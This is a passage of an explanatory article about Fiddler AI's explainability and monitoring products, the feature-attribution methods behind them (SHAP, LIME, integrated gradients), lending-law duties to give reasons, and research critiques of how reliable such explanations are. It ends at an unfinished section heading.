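# Fiddler AI and whether commercial explainability tools deliver accountability

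## What Fiddler sells and how it explains a prediction

Fiddler AI is an American company whose software explains and monitors other companies' AI systems. Banks, insurers and employers use machine-learning models to score people, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to see the reasons for a score. Fiddler's software uses a separate method to work out reasons after the fact, producing what researchers call a post-hoc explanation. The company says that these explanations, along with its records of what models do, give customers accountability. Critics doubt that such explanations are reliable, and even a reliable one may not make anyone answerable for a decision.

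Krishna Gade, the chief executive, and Amit Paka founded Fiddler in 2018. *AI Explains AI*, Martin's profile on Nvidia's blog, reports that Gade had led the Facebook team behind "Why am I seeing this post?", a feature that tells users why an item appears in their news feed. The job-matching site Hired was an early customer, and by March 2026 Fiddler's customers also included Nielsen, the US Navy, Mastercard, Ally and AIG. Fortune (2021) reported that IBM, Microsoft and Google were already selling similar tools. When it announced new funding in January 2026, Fiddler said it had moved from explaining single predictions to watching how models change in use, and then to controlling AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler, reportedly for $400 million (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike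 moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*).

### Explanations, observability and guardrails

Fiddler now sells three kinds of product, which the debate about such companies often treats as one. An explanation concerns one output of one model, such as one loan applicant's score. Observability means recording and analyzing what a deployed system does. For a predictive model, that means checking whether accuracy is falling or incoming data have drifted from the training data. For an agent, it means keeping a trace, the step-by-step record of model calls, tool calls and outputs on one task. Guardrails are filters that check text going into or out of an AI system and can block it, for instance because it contains personal data.

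Each of Fiddler's tools can fail while the others work. A trace may record every step of a loan decision correctly while the explanation of the score is wrong, and a guardrail can stop an abusive reply without showing why the model wrote it. Customers may also adopt the tools at different times. Fiddler's case study *Leading Consumer Lending Platform Delivers Trusted ML Solutions Using AI Observability* describes an unnamed lender that began with monitoring and left wider use of explainability tools for later.

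Fiddler's claims also differ by product. In October 2025 its product page *Explainable AI with AI Observability* offered customers "faithful explanations" of models from any platform. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, so experiments can provide evidence for or against this claim. Fiddler's claim for observability is wider. In November 2026 its *Visibility, Context, and Control for Agentic and Predictive AI* told customers that they could "record every decision, action, evaluation, and policy outcome for complete accountability". No experiment on a model could settle that claim, because accountability is a relation between people or institutions.

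### What accountability requires

The standard account of that relation comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens says accountability holds between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which may ask questions and pass a judgment that can have consequences for the actor. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The consequences can be fines, civil remedies or a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's findings.

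Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them an actor only supplies information and commits itself to nothing. He also argues that transparency is a precondition of accountability but is not enough, because it does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise the information.

Bovens had the European Union in mind, but researchers on algorithms have since drawn on his model widely, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people whom a system has harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. When a loan is refused, the lender is the actor, and the applicant, a regulator or a court could be the forum. Fiddler is neither actor nor forum, but supplies the lender with material for an account. On Bovens's model, according to *Accountability Capture*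 (2025), records support accountability where they help someone give an account to a forum. Whether Fiddler can deliver "complete accountability" therefore depends on who outside the lender can see the records, ask about them and act on the answers, which the software alone cannot settle.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Fiddler explains predictions mostly through feature attributions. A feature is one input to a model, such as income, and its attribution is a score for how much it contributed to one prediction.

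Every attribution needs a baseline, the input or set of inputs with which the explained case is compared. Even if a points system adds two points for each extra thousand dollars of income, nobody can say how much income contributed without choosing another income to compare it with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace this need to how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

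Complex models raise a further difficulty, because their features interact. Low income may matter little to a borrower without debts and a great deal to one with many. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction and the baseline prediction. The Shapley value of feature i is

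φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here s is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the change in the model's output, relative to the baseline, when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is therefore how much the output changes when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The result is the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

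Most models require a value in every field, so to treat a feature as absent, the software must replace its value with another. It can use the baseline's value, or insert values from many other records and average the results. Zero is often a bad substitute because, as Fiddler warns in its documentation, it may have a meaning of its own, such as zero income on a credit application.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt to give an approval score between 0 and 1. The applicant earns $30,000 and owes $40,000. The baseline is an accepted applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $10,000. All the numbers are invented.

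| Features taken from the applicant | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | $60,000 | $10,000 | 0.80 |
| Income | $30,000 | $10,000 | 0.60 |
| Debt | $60,000 | $40,000 | 0.70 |
| Both (the applicant) | $30,000 | $40,000 | 0.20 |

The gap to explain is 0.60. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 0.20, and debt then lowers it by 0.40. If debt changes first, it lowers the score by 0.10, and income then lowers it by 0.50. The averages are −0.35 for income and −0.25 for debt, which add up to −0.60. Fiddler's display would also show them as percentages, −58% and −42%.

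Now suppose the baseline is someone who owes $10,000 but earns $30,000, the same income as the applicant. That person scores 0.60, so the gap shrinks to 0.40. Because their incomes are the same, income gets an attribution of zero and debt accounts for the whole gap. The model and the applicant's score have not changed. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the applicant scored lower than a better-paid borrower, and the second explains why the applicant scored lower than a borrower with the same income. A lender who chooses the baseline can therefore decide whether income appears among the reasons, without falsifying any arithmetic.

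Fiddler acknowledges this in its documentation, cautioning that "feature attributions combine model behavior with characteristics of the data distribution". *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), a paper from inside the company, recommends that users choose the comparison group deliberately.

### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

SHAP is a family of methods that use Shapley values to compute feature attributions. Most of them approximate, because the number of feature combinations to score grows from four with two features to more than a billion with thirty. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They start from the average prediction and define the value of a set of features as the model's expected output when only those features are known. They also proved that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature,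 only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, scores a sample of combinations and estimates the attributions by weighted linear regression. It usually treats the features as independent, so it may score combinations that no real applicant would have. In an undated post, *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP*, Fiddler's writers say they know of no systematic study of how good the approximation is.

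LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs on nearby inputs. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and records the complex model's output on each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. The linear model only has to be accurate near the original case and may be badly wrong elsewhere. LIME's inventors acknowledged that it can fail even nearby if the complex model is too nonlinear there. They also noted that switching patches of a photograph on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". LIME is closely related to Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields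 Shapley values when its inventors' rule-of-thumb weights are replaced with suitable ones.

Integrated gradients takes a different route and needs a model whose output has a slope, such as a neural network. Reading off the slope at the input itself does not work well. Where the output has already levelled off the slope is zero, and the feature that raised the output would get no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues instead move all the features together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and add up the slopes on the way:

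attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 calls to the model usually give a good enough estimate. For pictures, researchers tend to use an uninformative baseline such as a black image, which the model scores near zero, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes. A drawback is that black pixels in the real picture then always get an attribution of zero. A loan application has no obvious equivalent of the black image.

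Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly from the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the entire rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the final inputs. The Shapley value credits half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. The researchers thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Each method has a proof that it alone satisfies a list of reasonable conditions, so the proofs give customers little help in deciding which method to trust.

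### Which methods Fiddler supplies

In July 2026 Fiddler's documentation listed these methods:

- SHAP, in its Kernel SHAP form, and Fiddler SHAP, the company's own variant, which compares a case with many baselines and can attach confidence intervals to the results
- Tree SHAP, a faster version for models built from decision trees, which is off by default
- permutation, which puts random values in place of one feature and averages the change in the prediction
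- zero reset and mean reset, which set one feature to zero or to its average
- integrated gradients, and a variant of it for images

In its software reference of November 2026, Fiddler recommended Fiddler SHAP for most uses. The choice matters because permutation and the reset methods change one feature at a time and do not divide the effect of interactions among the features. In the loan example with the first baseline, restoring income alone raises the applicant's score by 0.50 and restoring debt alone raises it by 0.40. These add up to 0.90, although the gap is only 0.60.

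LIME appears in neither the documentation's list nor the software reference. Fiddler does not supply it, but customers can install their own explanation methods, so some may run LIME on the platform. Criticism of LIME therefore does not apply directly to Fiddler's product, though some of it applies to similar methods such as Kernel SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificially altered inputs and fit a linear regression to the outputs, so an objection to that procedure applies to both, but an objection to LIME's choice of weights does not apply to Kernel SHAP.

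## The case for explanations like Fiddler's

Defenders of explanation tools can accept that attributions change with the baseline. They reply that an attribution has a definite meaning once its user states the baseline and the margin of error, and that lenders have to give reasons for refusals anyway. Merrick and Taly of Fiddler made the most careful argument for the first point in 2019, when they showed that SHAP could credit a feature the model never used and proposed a fix.

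### A flaw in SHAP

Their example is a moving company that scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, sex and whether the person is a good lifter. Out of every 100 applicants, 50 are men who lift well, 40 are men who lift poorly, 10 are women who lift poorly, and none are women who lift well. The model scores applicants on sex alone, giving every man 1 and every woman 0, so the average score is 0.90. A man who lifts well scores 1, and the explanation has to divide the 0.10 difference from the average between his two features.

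SHAP's original definition uses the score we would expect if we knew only some of the applicant's features. Learning that the applicant is male raises the expected score from 0.90 to 1. Every good lifter in the pool is male, so learning only that he lifts well also raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole 0.10 increase, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.05. An auditor who read those scores would conclude that the model weighs sex and ability equally, although it ignores ability.

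Kernel SHAP, the version that Fiddler supplies, fills in a missing feature with values from the whole pool, regardless of the applicant's other features. Changing someone's lifting ability then doesn't change the score, so ability gets 0 and sex gets the full 0.10. Both calculations are correct. The original definition measures what lifting ability reveals about the likely score, while Kernel SHAP measures how the model uses it, which is what someone checking for sex discrimination wants to know. Merrick and Taly proved that a feature the model ignores always gets zero if the missing values come from the same baseline group whichever features are present.

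Kernel SHAP's scores can still puzzle a reader. Suppose a second model outputs 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. It treats sex and lifting alike, yet Kernel SHAP gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. Comparing the applicant with one kind of person at a time shows why.

| Compared with | Share of pool | Sex | Lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who lifts poorly | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
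| Man who lifts poorly | 40% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Man who lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Sex gets a low score because nine in ten applicants are male, so most comparisons are between two men. When the comparison is with a woman who lifts poorly, sex accounts for half of the total score.

### Choosing the comparison and measuring the error

Merrick and Taly proved that this holds in general. An attribution computed against a group is the average of the attributions computed against each member of the group. Their repair follows from that result. The user should first choose a comparison group that fits the question. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, for instance, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, and leave out the rest of the class. The software then draws N members of the group, computes the attributions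 against each one, and reports a 95% confidence interval:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the N attributions) / √N

Finally, the user should look at how the individual attributions spread out before trusting their average.

They tried this on a model that forecasts hourly bike rentals, explaining its forecast of 210 for nine o'clock one evening. With 100 randomly chosen comparison hours, the hour of day had an attribution of −10 rentals, but the confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so it was unclear whether the hour had raised or lowered the forecast. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. The standard SHAP software warns users who supply more than 100 comparison cases, so they can easily end up with a sample as small as the first one.

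The narrower interval is precise, but the average inside it is misleading. An average attribution of about 3 rentals suggests that the hour hardly matters, yet the hour had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It added 140 rentals when compared with a cluster of quiet hours, where the average forecast was 28, and subtracted 247 when compared with a cluster of busy hours, where the average forecast was 375. These effects nearly cancel in the overall average. A confidence interval measures how precisely the software has estimated an average, so a user who sees only the interval would miss the cancellation. For such cases, Merrick and Taly suggest sorting the comparisons into clusters and explaining each cluster separately.

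When there are many features, the software only estimates the Shapley values, and the formula for the intervals works only if those estimates are right on average. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that Kernel SHAP's regression meets this condition, though their experiments showed no sign of bias. Fiddler lists its own variant among methods that use Kernel SHAP, so the caveat probably applies to its product too.

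Their loan example shows how the choice of comparison can affect an applicant. They trained a model on data from Lending Club to predict default, then examined a high-income borrower whom the model scored at 0.28 and would have rejected. They compared the borrower first with all applicants and then only with those the model would accept.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
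|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The margins of error were below 0.001, so chance does not explain the differences. The first comparison makes debt, credit score and income look irrelevant to the rejection, because it includes other applicants who would be rejected too. The second comparison is more useful to a borrower who asks why the lender said no.

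### What Fiddler's customers see

Fiddler built much of this into its product. According to the documentation, Fiddler SHAP attaches confidence intervals and can identify clusters of cases that need different explanations. Customers call the software through a code library, the Python client. The reference page for one version shows that they can request an explanation with a confidence level, 95% by default, and define the comparison group with a database query. The sample requests on that page use 100 and 300 comparison cases. In the bike example, going from 100 to 300 would have narrowed the interval by a factor of about 1.7, which is probably too little to settle whether the hour raised or lowered the forecast.

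Fiddler's tour of the screen that explains a single prediction describes two numbers for each feature, an attribution and a percentage. It doesn't mention an interval, though the display may still offer one. The baseline is usually close to the average prediction for the reference data. If those data cover all applicants, the display makes the same broad comparison that hid income and credit score in the Lending Club case. According to Fiddler's *Explainability REST API Guide*, the software returns intervals when a customer asks which features matter across a whole dataset. Fiddler's *ExplainMethod*, a reference page for programmers, describes Fiddler SHAP as a faster version of SHAP and doesn't mention intervals.

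A customer who writes code can therefore follow most of Merrick and Taly's advice. A loan officer or compliance manager who works from the two numbers in the tour would rely on the bare average they warned about. To defend an attribution to a regulator, the lender would also need to record the comparison group and the margin of error.

### The reasons lenders must give

American lenders cannot wait for researchers to settle which explanation method is best. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. The regulations discourage listing more than four reasons and prescribe no method for finding them. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark,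 with the average of all applicants, or in another way that gives similar results.

These rules fit Merrick and Taly's approach well, since giving a reason for refusal already means comparing the applicant with someone else. But they leave lenders free to choose the baseline, and that choice determines whether income appears on the list of reasons.

For a time, federal guidance addressed the quality of such explanations. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on refusals based on complex algorithms, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, reminded lenders that they must "validate the accuracy" of methods that approximate a model to explain it, but did not say how. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample refusal forms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), a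 nonprofit that counted 67 withdrawn documents, argued that lawyers could still use them in litigation. The statutory duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars and remains in force, but lenders no longer have an official statement that they must check whether their explanation method is accurate.

European law gives the individual a more direct claim. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case against the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after the firm's automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a firm claims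 trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, a forum in Bovens's sense, which decides what the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers credit scoring, among other uses. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank could not pass that duty to Fiddler. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a separate chapter from Article 86.

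A lender could meet these duties by using a model simple enough to read directly, but it might lose some accuracy. Blattner and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical model with one weight per feature, to predict card defaults. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while their best machine-learning model scored 0.87. They did not try to build the best possible simple model, so the real gap may be smaller.

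### A test of seven companies' tools

Blattner and colleagues also tested whether commercial tools can supply such reasons. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of these tools for lending. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and Stanford's business school collaborated on the study. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. JPMorgan Chase, Flourish Ventures and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, whose parent company later appeared among Fiddler's customers, funded the work. The researchers hid which company produced which result and changed the code names between chapters, so outsiders cannot tell how Fiddler did, or whether it was among the six companies that worked on reasons for refusal.

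The researchers used a national credit bureau's records on more than 600,000 credit card applicants. They built two simpler models with 44 features each and two complex ones with 652. They then picked 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to one of the complex models, and treated them as rejected. For each applicant, five companies named the four features that contributed most to the rejection. The researchers added four sets of answers from free versions of SHAP and LIME.

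Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly, in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four named features. If those features explain the rejection, the model should reject the matching applicants too. Second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favor and checked whether the predicted risk fell. The averages for the complex models were as follows.

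| How the tool chose four features | Matching applicants the model accepted | Rejected applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, counting only features that raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance. Small choices in how SHAP was applied also affected the results. Some tools ranked features by the size of their attribution and ignored its sign, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. When tools did this, up to 24% of the matching applicants were accepted. Results were closer on the logistic regression, where LIME did better than SHAP on the second test, with 16% of applicants approved compared with 9%.

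The figures for SHAP are good evidence that its attributions contain real information about a model, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to it. Credit records contain many overlapping measures, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and a tool that named the wrong one could still find matching applicants whom the model rejects. To check for this, the researchers also changed the feature most closely correlated with each named feature. With the better SHAP tools, changing the named features always moved the prediction more than changing their correlates.

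Those tools still often disagreed with one another. On the complex models, two of them typically agreed on fewer than two of the four features each named for the same applicant. Blattner and colleagues say that grouping related features removes much of the disagreement, but their numbers only partly support this. Grouping by the kind of information raised the overlap from 1.8 features to 2.3. It reached 3.1 only when they sorted all the features into four broad types of loan product, where agreement is easy. Lenders group features before writing to applicants, but the study could not test that step because the credit bureau required the researchers to conceal what some features were.

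The tools were much worse at telling people what to change, which is close to what the European court had in mind. The researchers asked companies for realistic steps that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on average. For the two complex models, they worked for 36% and 27%, even though the tools proposed an average of 62 and 137 changes per person. Many of these changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For about a third of applicants, the suggested steps shared no features with the reasons the same company had given for the refusal, so an accurate list of reasons can be useless as advice.

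### Explaining a disparity and reducing it

Lenders also use explanations to look for discrimination. Under the fair-lending rules that Blattner and colleagues described in 2023, a lender whose model rejected minority applicants more often might have to adopt a less discriminatory model if one met its business needs about as well. Lenders have traditionally identified the features that contribute most to the gap in rejection rates, then dropped or altered them.

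The better tools could find such features, but when companies recommended dropping them, the new models usually predicted defaults less well and were little fairer. The models had hundreds of overlapping features, so others could probably stand in for the ones removed. Automated searches did much better. The research team built one method that trained models to reduce both prediction errors and the gap between groups, and varied the weight on each to produce a range of models. Another method tried many combinations of features and settings without using data on race, leaving people to compare the results afterwards. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper from the project, reports that four of the seven companies submitted recommendations for this part.

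In one comparison, the complex starting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. The fairest models from three automated searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and approvals of other applicants by 2, 0 and 8. They also approved more loans that went bad, and the rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. The gains in fairness largely held up on a new set of applicants with a different mix of groups, including when the companies had not used those data in their search.

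## The case against relying on these explanations

The lending study judged tools by their average results over thousands of applicants, but a rejected applicant gets one explanation of one decision. Critics argue that this explanation may change when nothing important has changed, or contradict the one another method would have produced. They also argue that it may mislead the applicant about how to get a better result, or serve the interests of the lender that chose it. These objections apply to some of Fiddler's methods more than others.

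### Unstable explanations

LIME can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next because each run makes a new random set of altered copies of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an earlier test on images in which LIME highlighted different patches on different runs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME "unstable by design" for this reason and says SHAP's results also vary with sampling. Kernel SHAP draws feature combinations and comparison cases at random, though larger samples reduce the variation.

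Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near each input for the one whose explanation differed most, then dividing the change in the attributions by the change in the input. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighboring inputs. On pictures of handwritten digits, small changes affected all the methods tested, including integrated gradients, and LIME most of all. Because the search looks for the worst neighbor, these results don't show how much explanations usually change.

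*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on two simple kinds of model and found SHAP the most stable, measured by the same ratio. LIME was the least stable overall but the most accurate on two other measures. A method could also be perfectly stable and useless if it gave everyone the same explanation, so stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness.

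Some of the instability in explanations comes from the model. If a lender's model treats people very differently on either side of a debt threshold, faithful explanations of two similar applicants should differ. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that smoother models guarantee more stable explanations from several methods, including SHAP. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a similar proof for a variant of LIME. The explanation can change faster if the model has steeper slopes, and more slowly if the altered copies of the input are more spread out. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see its quirks, but they think someone trying to understand what the model predicts needs an explanation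 at least as stable as the model.

For Fiddler's customers, randomness is the easier problem to manage. Integrated gradients gives the same answer each time if the baseline and number of steps do not change, and Fiddler SHAP's confidence intervals show the noise from sampling comparison cases. But each interval applies to only one input, so it cannot show whether a nearly identical applicant would get different reasons. A customer would have to generate explanations for slightly altered copies of the case to find out.

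### Methods that contradict one another

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all said the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had contributed to it.

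The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and used them to compare six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. They ran the comparison on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

- For a neural network with seven features about defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
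- Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which had 20 features.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.
- On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement).

Sampling noise cannot explain much of this. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and for the defendants they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 feature combinations.

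They then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose to rely on Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and on one of the slope-based methods only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation that exposes a strange or biased model should look wrong.

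Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's finding that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore represents 12 people.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while Shapley values divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, so the two can rank features differently. A user who has to give one list of reasons must still choose between them. Fiddler's customers face this choice because the platform offers several methods. A lender that settles on one method in advance can't pick the most convenient explanation case by case, but it may still have chosen a method that answers the wrong question.

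### What an attribution cannot predict

Suppose a model has one input and computes f(x) = 6x − 4x². The baseline is 0, where the output is 0, and the applicant's value is 1, where the output is 2. Because there is only one feature, SHAP and integrated gradients both give it +2. But the curve peaks at 0.75, so raising the value from 1 to 1.1 would lower the output to 6.6 − 4.84 = 1.76. An applicant who saw only the +2 might wrongly conclude that a higher value would raise the score further.

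In a second model, g(x) = 2x, the input also gets an attribution of +2, but raising the input to 1.1 raises the output to 2.2. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

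For any such method, every combination of behavior near the applicant and attribution is possible in some model. The attribution depends partly on what the model does near the baseline, so two models can behave identically around the applicant but differ enough elsewhere to produce completely different scores.

It follows that no rule for reading attributions, such as "positive means more is better", works for every model. Let a be the rule's chance of being right on the worst model for which raising the feature helps, and b its chance on the worst model for which raising it hurts. Then

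a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

The proof requires that some of the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model be flexible enough to bend in the required way. Neural networks usually are, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly. Models built from decision trees change in steps, so they don't strictly meet the second condition as written, but they can also reverse direction between the baseline and the applicant.

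A theorem about the worst model might not matter much for ordinary ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution pointed the wrong way between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature was better than lowering it, within 10% of its range, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because they depend on the model's behavior near the case being explained, but no method did well on images.

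The researchers propose testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of the cases where the model was sensitive to them, with no false alarms. That calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change as its inputs change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

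Defenders can fairly reply that +2 correctly measures how far the prediction is above the baseline, which is a different question. The lending study fits this distinction, since its tools were better at finding reasons than at advising applicants on what to change.

The objection applies fully to Fiddler SHAP and integrated gradients when customers use them to predict the effect of a change. Fiddler's reset methods lack completeness, so the theorems don't cover them, but resetting x to zero in the first example also gives +2 and can lead to the same mistake. More samples and narrower confidence intervals would not help, because the attribution is already exact.

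### Features that could not have changed the result

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that exact Shapley values can rank features in a misleading order. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature that belongs to none of these sets is irrelevant to that output.

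In one example, a model has four yes-or-no features, A, B, C and D. It outputs 1 only when A is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. If all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing A alone leaves that output the same, but changing B, C or D alone turns it to 1. Yet the Shapley values for this input, with all possible inputs as the baseline, rank A as the most important feature.

| Feature | Relevant to this output? | Shapley value | Score after the repair below |
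|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.17 | 0 |
| B, C and D (each) | Yes | −0.12 | 0.33 |

A's high score comes from other inputs. The Shapley value takes into account all possible combinations of B, C and D, and across these the output is 1 only when A is 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features, leaving out the two functions whose output never changes. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for only about 10% of individual inputs. It happened between features with the same sign for only about 1% of inputs, so a lender that lists only features pushing toward refusal would avoid many of these errors. Real lending models are also not random draws from all possible functions, so their error rates may differ.

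Whether A's score is an error depends on the question being asked. The model uses A, so the score is consistent with Merrick and Taly's proof that ignored features get zero. But a rejected applicant could reasonably feel misled if the main reason given in the letter could have been different without changing the refusal. This criticism applies to Kernel SHAP, and therefore to Fiddler's version of it.

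Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but changes how sets of features are scored. A set scores 1 if fixing the values of its features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Political scientists measure voting power similarly, giving a party credit only when its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In the example, a set guarantees the output only if it contains B, C and D, so those three share the credit equally and A gets none.

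Checking a guarantee against every possible input takes too long for large models, so the software that computes the new scores checks it against a sample. If the sample contains no counterexample, a relevant feature can look irrelevant. The scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted in an applicant's favor.

The three researchers compared the top-ranked features under the old and new scores, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on one of adults' incomes and 0 on one of handwritten digits. They describe these results as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data. Low overlap counts against SHAP only if one already accepts the researchers' definition of relevance. Fiddler's list of methods does not include the new scoring method, though a customer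 could install it.

### When the lender explains its own decision

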